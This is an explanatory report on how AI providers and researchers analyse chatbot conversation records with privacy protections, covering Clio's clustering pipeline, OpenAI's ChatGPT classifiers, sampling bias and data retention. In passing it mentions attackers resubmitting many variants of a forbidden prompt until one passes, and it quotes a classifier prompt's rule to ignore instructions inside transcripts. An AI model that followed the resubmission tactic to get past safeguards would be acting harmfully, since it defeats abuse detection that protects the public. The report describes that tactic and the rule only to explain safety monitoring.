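# Privacy-preserving analysis of how deployed chatbots are used, and which access channels it covers

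## What usage analysis is for and how people reach a deployed model

Usage analysis is the study of what people do with an AI model once it is in public use. It relies on conversation records held by the provider, the company that runs the model and gives others access to it. Large providers hold many millions of these conversations, and very few people have permission to read them. Privacy-preserving usage analysis uses software to process the conversations and shows analysts only descriptions of groups, such as the percentage of conversations about computer programming.

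*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is typical of this work. Using 250,000 conversations from a single week, Anthropic estimated that 5.75% of American conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. If the last figure is a share of the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so the sample shows that such requests are rare but offers little basis for describing them.

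### What a provider stores

Someone who signs up for a chatbot as a private individual has a consumer plan, free or paid, and the provider collects a lot of data about them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in its *Europe privacy policy* that it collects users' prompts, any files, images, audio or video they upload, and data from services they connect. It also collects account details (name, date of birth, payment information), the internet address and time of each request, the type of device and a rough location. Usage data means the conversations together with details of this kind.

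Users control part of this record. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic remove it from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep other chats for up to five years in de-identified form if the user lets it train models on them, and for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them.

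### Why tests and surveys leave a gap

Providers test their models before release, partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues argued in *Clio* (2024) that testers can check only for problems they have already thought of. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Its staff had red-teamed the model, but they still examined a large sample of real sessions afterwards because they did not believe they had foreseen everything. Testing also cannot show how many people make a given request, only what the model does when someone makes it.

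People misreport their own habits when asked directly, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) noted in *How People Use ChatGPT* that no existing survey could track how much people chatted or what about. Collecting what people post online about their chatbots may be even less reliable. One such collection, compiled by hand from sites like Reddit and Quora, ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, while 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT records concerned relationships and personal reflection. Although the categories do not match exactly, the two findings are hard to reconcile.

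Researchers can still use surveys to ask people what they meant by a request and what they did with the answer, which cannot be determined from a conversation record. Tamkin and colleagues recommend surveys and interviews alongside their own method for that reason.

### Four obstacles to reading the records

Tamkin and colleagues name four obstacles to having staff read conversations and publish what they find. Users type sensitive personal and business information into chatbots. Reviewers would face repetitive work and, at times, distressing material. There are far too many conversations to read. Providers also worry that published usage data will tell competitors about their customers. This commercial worry had already affected outsiders. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) complained that wealthy vendors with vast stores of user queries often withheld them.

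A random sample of a few thousand messages would be enough to learn the common uses of a chatbot, even one as widely used as ChatGPT. By Chatterji and colleagues' count, people on consumer plans sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Reading them all, at ten seconds each, would take more than 900,000 people working eight hours a day. This volume becomes a problem when analysts are looking for something rare. To find one conversation of a kind that makes up 0.002% of the total, an analyst would have to go through 50,000 on average, intruding on 49,999 unrelated ones.

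### The access channels

People can reach a model through a chat window. Companies also build models into their own products through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets software send requests and receive replies. They can buy this access directly from the model's provider, through what is called a first-party API, or from a cloud company that resells it. For each of these access channels, it helps to distinguish the customer, who holds the account, from the end user, whose request the model answers.

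| Access channel | Everyday example | Provider's customer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | A student asks a chatbot on her phone to explain a chemistry problem | The student | The student |
| Business plan | A law firm buys accounts for its staff, and a paralegal summarizes a contract | The law firm | The paralegal |
| First-party API | An online shop's help window passes each shopper's question to a model | The shop | The shopper |
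| Cloud reseller | An insurer rents a model through its existing cloud account to draft letters | The cloud company, which sells on to the insurer | The insurer's clerk |
| Coding agent | A programmer tells an assistant to fix a bug, and it edits files and runs tests | Whoever holds the account: the programmer or an employer | The programmer |
| Downloaded model | A journalist runs a model on a laptop to sort interview notes | Nobody | The journalist |

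A model provider's customers can be very different from the end users. To build WildChat, a public dataset of about one million conversations, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered visitors a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's API. The research team was OpenAI's customer, while the end users came from 204,736 internet addresses and didn't need accounts. Counting OpenAI accounts would therefore have included a handful of researchers and missed the many thousands of people who used the chatbot.

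Channels also differ in what the provider keeps. On a business plan, conversations stay in the product so that staff can return to them, and OpenAI's policy lets the organization's administrators see them. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, replies and the output of its automated checks for up to 30 days in logs it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic also deletes API traffic within 30 days, with exceptions. According to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it may anonymize an organization's data for research if the contract permits. Some customers have zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store their prompts and replies after processing. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their own users' conduct.

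Zero data retention hinders safety work because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform, though it exempts some organizations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previews an automated system that looks for patterns across related requests while OpenAI's staff see only a limited warning signal.

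According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, when people use Claude through a cloud reseller, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. The same page shows that a coding agent is more a product that runs over other channels than a separate channel. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, follows consumer rules when a programmer signs in with a personal plan, and the cloud account's rules when the programmer connects through Bedrock. When a developer releases a model as an open-weight file for anyone to download and run, it receives no conversations from the downloaded copies.

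### From conversations to groups

The methods for studying these records use a few common techniques. A language model can summarise a conversation in one sentence and leave out identifying details, for instance "the user wants help wording a complaint to a landlord". An embedding represents such a summary as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clustering groups summaries whose lists are similar, and a model then gives each cluster a title and a description. A classifier, here a language model, assigns every message or conversation to one of the categories the analyst chose in advance. An aggregation threshold hides any group with too few accounts or conversations.

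Anthropic's Clio system combines summaries, embeddings, clusters and thresholds in one pipeline, while the ChatGPT researchers relied on classifiers. Some other methods add differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the published output.

Group-level analysis is needed because deleting names doesn't always hide who wrote a message. In an invented example, Ingrid Holm, the only vet on a small island, asks a chatbot how to tell her two nurses that she will sell the practice in spring because she has Parkinson's disease. Without her name and the island's name, the message still describes an island vet with two nurses, a diagnosis and a date for the sale, so her neighbours would recognize her at once. A group-level result would read something like "small-business owners planning how to tell staff about a sale", with a percentage beside it, and would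 appear only if enough different people had asked. Tamkin and colleagues similarly treat information as private if it could identify a small group or organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and replaced each IP address with a scrambled code. They acknowledged that researchers might still use the codes and browser details to link one person's conversations. This could connect an illness mentioned in one chat with an employer mentioned in another.

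Redaction is still useful as a first step. The ChatGPT researchers ran messages through an internal tool called Privacy Filter before classifying them. OpenAI released an open-weight model of the same name in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Publishing results at the group level protects people better, but a wrong category is hard to notice if nobody may read the conversations behind it.

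### From public datasets to outside researchers

The first large collections came from academics who offered free access to chatbots. In September 2023, Zheng and colleagues released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations held between April and August by visitors to a free website with 25 models. They embedded the prompts from 100,000 of these conversations, sorted them into 20 clusters and had GPT-4 summarize each cluster's topic. Clio later used much the same method. Two of the clusters were full of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted.

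WildChat followed in May 2024. In a sample of its English conversations, about 62% opened with a request for help with writing, much of it creative. A later edition holds 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in daily traffic. Anyone can read the conversations in these datasets and check a claim against them, which no provider's statistics allow, but the datasets are a poor guide to how the average person uses a chatbot.

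Anthropic published Clio in December 2024, with an analysis of one million conversations from its free and Pro plans. The company had renamed the system Anthropic Insights by August 2026, but this report calls it Clio. OpenAI released its study of ChatGPT in September 2025 and now publishes regular updates called Signals.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders pose questions about usage. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to propose projects using approved usage data, under a confidentiality agreement and without access to conversations. Researchers publish through a review process agreed with the company. OpenAI lists 14 researchers or teams in the first cohort. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed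 a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code. Anthropic collected the data, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic limited its right of review to user privacy, its own confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. This gives outsiders more freedom than before, but they still depend on the provider's tool and on the records the provider chose to run through it.

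Outsiders have to judge these findings without seeing the conversations behind them. How much the findings are worth depends on whether the published groups can be trusted and preserve privacy, and on whose use they describe. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data* probably underrepresents business and technical use because it leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent.

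## How conversations become described clusters

Clio turns a sample of conversations into a tree of titled groups, each shown with its number of conversations. A mistake in an early step carries through to the finished tree. Tamkin and colleagues described the steps below in 2024.

| Step | What goes in | What does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Stored conversations | Random selection, sometimes with a model as a filter | Transcripts |
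| Facet extraction | One transcript and one question | Claude 3 Haiku, or a simple program | A short summary, a category or a number |
| Embedding | One summary | all-mpnet-base-v2, a public embedding model | A list of 768 numbers |
| Clustering | The lists for all summaries | k-means | Up to thousands of groups |
| Naming | 50 summaries from a group and 50 from just outside it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A title and a two-sentence description |
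| Hierarchy | Titles and descriptions | k-means and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A few dozen broad groups with narrower ones beneath them |

Another model checks the cluster descriptions for private information before analysts see them. The method has changed little since 2024. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) still describes embeddings and k-means, and its prompts are much like the earlier ones.

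### Drawing the sample

An analyst usually begins with a random sample of Claude.ai traffic. For a narrower study, a model can screen the sample first. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude 3 Haiku flagged conversations related even loosely to American politics or voting, and Clio then processed the flagged conversations.

Anthropic has drawn its samples in two ways. In some cases it picked conversations at random, so short and long ones were equally likely to be selected. In others it picked the model's replies at random and then removed duplicates so that each conversation appeared only once. The second method is more likely to include conversations with many replies.

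Suppose a service holds 1,000 conversations. The model replied twice in 900 of them and 20 times in the other 100. If an analyst samples conversations directly, the long ones make up 10% of the sample on average. But they contain 2,000 of the 3,800 replies, or about 53%. If the analyst instead samples a few replies and takes the conversations they came from, two replies will rarely come from the same conversation, so removing duplicates changes almost nothing and the long conversations make up about 53% of the sample.

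The bias shrinks as the sample grows. If each reply has probability $p$ of selection, a conversation with $n$ replies enters the sample with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. In this example, long conversations make up about 50% of the sample when 1% of replies are drawn and about 34% when 10% are drawn. When every reply is drawn, they make up their true share of 10%, because each conversation then appears exactly once.

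Sampling by reply also shortens the transcript Clio receives, which ends at the latest sampled reply. If only one of a conversation's 20 replies is sampled, about half of the conversation is missing on average. With direct sampling, the transcript runs up to the most recent turn.

Tamkin and colleagues ranked common uses by directly sampling a million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024. To compare languages, they sampled replies instead, which yielded 2,281,911 conversations. Percentages from the two analyses are therefore not strictly comparable. Direct sampling suits questions about why people open a chat, while sampling replies comes closer to showing how the model's work divides among tasks. Neither method counts people, so someone who opens forty chats in a week has forty chances of appearing in a direct sample.

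### Asking the same question of every conversation

A facet is one attribute that Clio extracts from every conversation in the sample. A simple program can compute a facet such as the number of turns. For most other facets, a model reads the transcript and produces a category (such as the language), a score (such as how concerning the conversation is, from 1 to 5) or a short summary. Analysts can combine facets to find, for example, which requests are unusually common in Japanese.

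The summary of the user's request matters most for clustering. The prompt contains the transcript and the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model must answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns, and without assuming good or bad faith. Anthropic also supplies the opening words of the answer, so every summary begins the same way. As a result, the summaries differ mostly in content, and the same request made in Spanish and in Korean can end up in the same cluster.

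Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat, which they can print because the dataset is public. In one, a user asks for a caption for a reel (a short social media video) about why local small businesses should use video marketing. Clio's summary describes a request for a reel caption about the benefits of *digital* marketing for small businesses. The change from "video" to "digital" does little harm here, but the later steps use only the summary, so a researcher studying demand for video marketing would miss this conversation.

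The question also determines which conversations count as similar. If the question were about the user's style of prompting, the caption request might be grouped with other one-line commands, whatever their subject. Small differences in the question's wording matter too. Anthropic had its outside research partners try their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

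### Grouping the summaries

Each summary's embedding is a point in a 768-dimensional space, where summaries with similar meanings lie close together. Only written summaries need embeddings, because Clio can tally languages and scores directly.

Clio then applies k-means, a method from the 1950s for dividing points into a chosen number of groups. According to EPFL's *k-means*, a teaching page from the Swiss university, the method tries to make the following total as small as possible:

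$$J=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x\in S_c}\lVert x-m_c\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the total, and $k$ is the number of clusters, which the analyst sets in advance. The set $S_c$ contains the number lists in cluster $c$, one for each summary, and $x$ is any one of them. The centroid $m_c$ is the average of these lists. The term $\lVert x-m_c\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between a summary's list and its centroid, calculated by subtracting the two lists number by number, squaring each difference and adding the squares. The inner sum adds these squared distances within one cluster, and the outer sum adds the totals for all $k$ clusters.

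Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the usual algorithm places $k$ centroids, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. No round can increase the total squared distance from points to their centroids, so the process always stops. The resulting division may not be the best one, and it depends on where the centroids started.

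A toy example with two numbers per summary shows how much this can matter. Let the first number stand for the subject and the second for the kind of help:

- explain a tax form: (0, 0)
- write a letter about a tax bill: (0, 1)
- explain a bread recipe: (3, 0)
- write a letter to a bakery: (3, 1)

With $k=2$ and starting centroids at (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), the algorithm puts the two tax requests together and the two bread requests together. Each point is 0.5 from its centroid, so the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1. With starting centroids at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), it puts the explanations in one cluster and the letters in the other. The total is now 4 × 2.25 = 9, which is much worse, yet every point is already nearest to its own centroid and the algorithm stops. An analyst would see either "taxes and bread" or "explanations and letters", and both are reasonable descriptions of the same four requests.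 (In a real embedding, no single number has such a tidy meaning.)

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that conversations vary continuously instead of forming separate groups. They tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well for dividing this continuous space into neighbourhoods. The boundaries are still partly arbitrary, and Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Small variations in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, while several small topics may be grouped into one.

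k-means also assigns every summary to exactly one cluster, however poorly it fits. Someone who asks for help with a CV and then for a soup recipe has one conversation, one summary and one place in the results. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic.

The value of $k$ increases with the sample size and can reach the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they could help someone work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it forming its own cluster. In its 2026 studies, Anthropic merged some clusters that were too small to meet the aggregation threshold, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

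### Writing the titles

At this point a cluster is only a set of summaries that lie near one another, and a model has to identify what they have in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that were closest to its centroid. Its task was to write a two-sentence description and a title of no more than ten words that would fit the first set and distinguish it from the second.

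The examples from outside the cluster keep the titles from becoming too general. A model given only caption requests might produce the title "Help with social media", which would apply equally well to a neighbouring cluster about choosing hashtags. The caption request from WildChat is in a cluster titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which specifies both the platform and the kind of text.

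A sample of fifty summaries covers half of a cluster of 100 but only 1% of a cluster of 5,000. In a large cluster, a minority use can easily be missing from the sample, and so from the title, even though its conversations still count toward the cluster's size.

### Building the hierarchy

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse at once, so Clio arranges them in levels. It embeds each cluster's title and description and uses k-means again to group the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, small enough to fit in one prompt. Claude reads each neighbourhood, along with the nearest clusters outside it, and proposes broader categories. It then merges near-duplicate categories from different neighbourhoods and assigns every cluster to the category that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of categories for each assignment so that their order does not influence the choice. After the assignments,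 Claude renames each category to match the clusters in it. The process repeats until the top level is small enough to browse.

Clio aims to shrink the number of clusters by the same factor at every level:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

In this formula, $n_l$ is the target number of clusters at level $l$, and $n_{l-1}$ is the number at the level below. $n_{\text{base}}$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are the numbers at the bottom and top levels, and $L$ is the number of levels. For example, to go from 1,000 clusters to 10 in three levels, each level should have a tenth as many as the one below, so the middle level should have 100. The prompts let Claude return up to 50% more or fewer categories than requested.

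The cluster of captions went into an intermediate category, "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", and then into a top category, "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs", which describes our small-business user well. But each base cluster moves up the hierarchy as a unit, so if the captions for "diverse topics" include some for holiday photographs, those conversations also count as business marketing.

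Other top categories are too broad to convey much. Tamkin and colleagues also traced a question about what is real in a philosophical sense, and a request to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". In another top category from WildChat, "Generate diverse digital content and marketing materials", most of the conversations were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Someone who saw only that title and its percentage would probably conclude that WildChat's users were doing marketing work, so top-level percentages need to be read together with the clusters beneath them.

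In Clio's interface, analysts can open the hierarchy of clusters branch by branch or zoom in on a two-dimensional map of them. They can also colour the map by another facet, such as language, to see where Spanish is common. The map is only for browsing and does not affect how conversations are grouped.

### Finding uses nobody thought to ask about

A researcher who sorts conversations into fixed categories must list the categories first. Any use missing from the list ends up under "other" or in the nearest category, where it is hard to see. Clustering can reveal uses nobody thought of beforehand, because the analyst fixes only a broad question, such as what task the user wants done. When many people want similar things, the summaries of their conversations lie close together and can form a cluster, which the model then titles.

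The million conversations from Claude.ai yielded thousands of clusters. In different clusters, people asked Claude to act as Dungeon Master (the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game), interpret their dreams, or help with models of traffic flow. Someone drawing up categories in advance might have included games, but probably not traffic flow. Clustering without preset categories also helps Anthropic's safety staff find many accounts sending similar requests, even when each conversation looks harmless.

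This freedom has limits. Clustering summaries of users' requests will not show how many users lost their temper unless the analyst adds a question about that. Rare uses can also be missed. If clusters contain 100 conversations on average, ten people doing something new will probably end up in a larger cluster whose title may well not mention them. Tamkin and colleagues therefore consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Someone must also look through the tree and notice surprising titles, which takes judgement and time.

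### What a run cost in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. They assumed an average conversation of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, plus a 300-token prompt and a 100-token summary. Extraction with Claude 3 Haiku cost $45.00, or 92% of the total. Naming the clusters with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet added $3.75, and building the hierarchy added $0.06.

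The figure for naming looks too low. With the estimate's 1,000 clusters, 100 summaries per naming prompt and 100 tokens per summary, the prompts would total about 10 million tokens, but the estimate includes only 1 million. Correcting this would raise the total cost to about $76, still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation. These figures use 2024 model prices, so they do not indicate what a run would cost today, but they show that cost was already no great obstacle to analysing conversations in bulk.

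### Related systems

Two research groups had published similar tools earlier in 2024. In *TnT-LLM*, Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) objected that people have always found it difficult to describe clusters clearly and consistently. Their system, built at Microsoft, does not use k-means. A language model summarizes each text, drafts a set of categories from the first batch of summaries, revises the set as it reads further batches, and checks the result in a final prompt. In a second phase, a language model labels a larger sample with the finished categories, and the researchers use these labels to train a small classifier that needs little compute to process the remaining texts.

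The analyst tells TnT-LLM what the categories are for and roughly how many to produce. Wan and colleagues applied it to conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. They let the model answer "other" or "undefined" so that they could measure how much the categories failed to cover. k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so its 100% coverage doesn't measure how well the clusters fit. TnT-LLM's categories can be applied unchanged to next month's conversations, whereas a new Clio run produces new clusters, which makes trends harder to follow. However, a use that first appears next month won't have its own TnT-LLM category.

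*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presented LLooM, a tool for analysing any collection of texts. LLooM condenses each text into a few short bullet points and clusters the points separately, so one text can contribute to several clusters. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, can leave out points that fit nowhere. GPT-4 then looks for patterns, or concepts, within each cluster and writes a name and a test for each concept, such as whether a text challenges traditional gender roles. Next, a model applies every test to every text. Texts that match no concepts, or only very general ones, can go through the process again.

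An analyst can read and change LLooM's tests, while a Clio cluster has no stated membership rule beyond distance from a centroid. Lam and colleagues reported that LLooM cost an average of $1.44 per run on samples of at most 200 texts, with about 80% of that spent on the tests. The total is at least 0.7 cents per text, roughly fifteen times Clio's estimated cost per conversation, although the texts and models were different. LLooM suits a researcher examining a few hundred texts closely, and Clio suits a provider with millions of conversations.

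Anthropic published Clio's main prompts, and others have since built open versions. *Kura*, an open-source library, reproduces Clio's summarizing, k-means clustering and hierarchy-building steps for companies that want to study their own chatbots. Its demonstration sorts 190 programming conversations into areas such as web development and machine learning in about 22 seconds. In *Show HN*, Phylliida (2025) announced a version that works with models on the user's own computer and shared results for about 400,000 conversations processed with Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Readers of those results can open individual conversations and judge whether a title fits.

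Researchers can also use these tools to discover categories in one dataset and apply them to another. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot M365 Copilot Chat, combined categories that TnT-LLM generated from WildChat with a list from product managers. WildChat's users were not a sample of office workers, so categories from their conversations alone could easily have missed workplace tasks. GPT-4.1-mini then classified the Copilot conversations using a prompt that contained the combined list.

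## Sorting messages into fixed categories

The main alternative to clustering is to choose the categories first, have a classifier label each message, and publish only how often each label occurs. For example, to measure how much people use ChatGPT for paid work, a classifier can label every message as work or not work, which gives a single percentage. Clustering would produce thousands of titled groups, and someone would still have to decide which of them count as work.

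The ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, shows how this works in practice.

### From a message to a label

For the main sample, the researchers randomly drew about 1.1 million conversations from consumer plans between 15 May 2024 and 26 June 2025 and took one message from each. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives a figure of 1.5 million conversations. The nearest figure in the paper is for a separate sample of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, used to compare groups of people, so OpenAI may have mixed up the two samples in its announcement. The usage shares below come from the sample of 1.1 million.

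Long conversations were no more likely to enter the sample than short ones, as with Clio's direct sampling. The researchers weighted the sample to match each day's total traffic, but those weights do not correct for conversation length, so the paper's "shares of messages" are closer to shares of conversations.

Each message went through Privacy Filter, the redaction tool, and then five classifiers labelled it. According to the paper, Privacy Filter showed "substantial alignment with human judgment" in internal tests.

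| Classifier | What it judges | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Whether the message is likely to be part of a job | Yes or no |
| Topic | What the user wants ChatGPT to do | 24, which the paper combines into seven groups |
| Intent | What kind of result the user is after | Asking, Doing or Expressing |
| Work activity | Which activity in O\*NET, a US government-backed database of occupations, fits best | 332, plus "Ambiguous" |
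| Interaction quality | Whether the user's next message shows satisfaction | Good, Bad or Unknown |

A single message is often meaningless by itself. In the paper's invented example, a user writes "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The classifiers therefore also received the ten preceding messages, each cut off at 5,000 characters because very long inputs can make the labels less reliable. The interaction-quality classifier also received the next two messages. It used GPT-5, while the other four classifiers used the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

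The prompts are short. The one that identifies work-related messages gives an example of each answer (rewriting an HR complaint is work, asking whether ice reduces pimples is not). It tells the model to reply with a single digit and not to follow any instructions in the transcript, since chatbot conversations contain many.

The researchers read no messages, and their software did not display the text. They worked with the labels alone. The longest list has only 333 labels, so a label reveals very little about the person who wrote the message.

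### Checking the labels against human readers

The researchers tested their prompts on public WildChat conversations that people also labelled. A commentary on the study in the blog Thoughtful Technologist points out that the test was small, at 149 conversations, and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another.

The usual measure of such agreement is kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

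Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two readers who agree on 80% of messages, when they would agree on 50% by chance, score 0.6. The human readers in the ChatGPT study scored 0.46 on topic, a moderate level of agreement, and 0.13 on interaction quality, barely better than chance.

When people disagree this much, there is no settled answer for the model to match. Chatterji and colleagues accept this and describe their labels as the best guesses a person would make, since their categories mostly concern what a user intended, which they never observe. They report that the model's labels correlated highly with human ones and that adding an "uncertain" option did not change the overall findings.

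I would not put much weight on the satisfaction results, though.

The study found about three Good interactions for every Bad one in late 2024 and more than four by July 2025, but these labels come from the classifier on which human readers agreed least. The study compared the labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the classifier's prompt has not been released.

Each label applies to one randomly chosen message, so a closing "thanks" affects the count only when it is the message drawn. The blog's other main complaint, that a "thanks" could turn a whole work conversation into a non-work one, therefore rests on a misreading of the method. Its criticism of the intent labels is stronger. When its author tried the prompt on a question about how to make an email look more professional, the result was Asking, although the writer probably wanted a better email, which would be Doing.

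Other researchers reuse the published prompts, so their work has the same weaknesses. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied the prompts to Australian conversations in WildChat without validating them again, on the grounds that the original study had already done so.

### Joining messages to jobs

The researchers also wanted to know whether lawyers use ChatGPT differently from salespeople. This required linking people's messages to their jobs, which can make anonymous records identifiable again. So they used a data clean room, a closed computing environment where two parties can run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records.

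An outside vendor gathered publicly available information on the education, occupation, seniority and employer size of about 130,000 users. The researchers could run an analysis only after a committee of six co-authors approved it and the vendor then approved the code. The clean room released results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, they would have appeared under a broader heading such as "medical professionals" or not at all. The vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

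Educated users in well-paid professional jobs were substantially more likely to use ChatGPT for work. Getting information was among the five most common work activities in nearly every occupation, as was making decisions and solving problems. These findings cover only people whose careers are publicly documented, who the researchers warn may not represent all users.

### What the counts showed

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work use also grew, from about 213 million messages a day to 716 million, but other use grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. New users account for little of the shift. The non-work share also rose among the people who had signed up earliest, and it stayed close to everyone else's throughout.

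The topics moved as well.

| Topic group | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, health) | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical Help (programming, calculation, data analysis) | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |

A category's share of messages can fall while its use grows. Total traffic grew more than fivefold over that year, so the number of Technical Help messages roughly doubled even though their share fell by more than half. The counts also don't show why the share fell. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to coding agents and the API, which their sample does not cover.

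Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40% of work messages. Around two-thirds of all Writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied. Tutoring and teaching made up 10% of all messages, so the "non-work" category includes a good deal of study.

Over the whole period, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% were Doing and 11% were Expressing, the label for messages that request neither information nor a task. Asking's share grew, and by late June 2025 it was 51.6%, compared with 34.6% for Doing. Among work messages, however, 56% were Doing.

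### OpenAI's reports in 2026

For the first release of Signals, in February 2026, OpenAI used the 2025 prompts to classify 100,000 messages from each month and added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Figures for a single US state draw on a small part of that sample and are less precise. The October 2026 release extends the series to September 2026.

The work share kept falling after the original study. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) described a steady decline from July 2024 through December 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports only that the balance was "in line with past trends", which could mean that the work share fell further or held steady. Within work use, the fastest-growing tasks included content creation and health-related documentation.

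The main finding of OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August with the first country-by-country data, is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. This compares two settings, so it doesn't show the shift over time that the title suggests, and in the original study Doing had been declining relative to Asking. The report also calls multimedia the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. Its share was already just over 7% in mid-2025, so the net gain over about a year was small, assuming the classifier has not changed.

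OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) connects messages to jobs in another way, taking users' occupations from the details they gave when signing up for ChatGPT Business. It classified more than 800,000 work messages from the same people's individual accounts and found that 61.5% concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation, such as when a salesperson analyses a customer dataset.

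These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers divided activities among occupations. They started from O\*NET's lists of tasks, added activities with sufficiently similar embeddings, and moved some common tasks into the generic group by hand. Chin and Richmond themselves warn that such lists describe how employers used to divide work, and will become less accurate if AI changes who does what.

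### Fixed categories compared with clusters

As the multimedia figure shows, fixed categories let readers directly compare a number from 2026 with one from 2025, because both count messages under the same heading. Clio's clusters change with every run, so they can't be compared directly in this way.

In a study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics, then clustered each country's conversations separately.

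Under OpenAI's categories, Writing and Technical Help made up roughly 45–50% of work conversations in every country. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* also lists those two as the main work uses in India. The clusters showed that people were writing CVs, job applications, professional emails and social media posts. They also included advice on earning money online, at nearly 6% of all conversations in India and Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's list has no category for either. The participants came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, which probably explains some of the interest in online earning.

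The study somewhat overstates what the fixed list missed. It presents Urdu–English translation, the largest cluster in Pakistan, as a use with no counterpart in OpenAI's scheme, but "Translation" is one of the scheme's 24 topics, and Pakistan had the highest share of it. Translation disappears as a separate category only when analysts combine the 24 topics into seven groups and count it as part of Writing.

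Clusters have the opposite weakness, because their sizes depend on how finely the analyst divides the data. The health cluster in Brazil held 9.2% of conversations. To compare countries, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had to group their clusters into ten broad themes, and the Brazilian health theme held 17.3%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who took the first from one study and the second from another would mistake the difference in grouping for a change in use.

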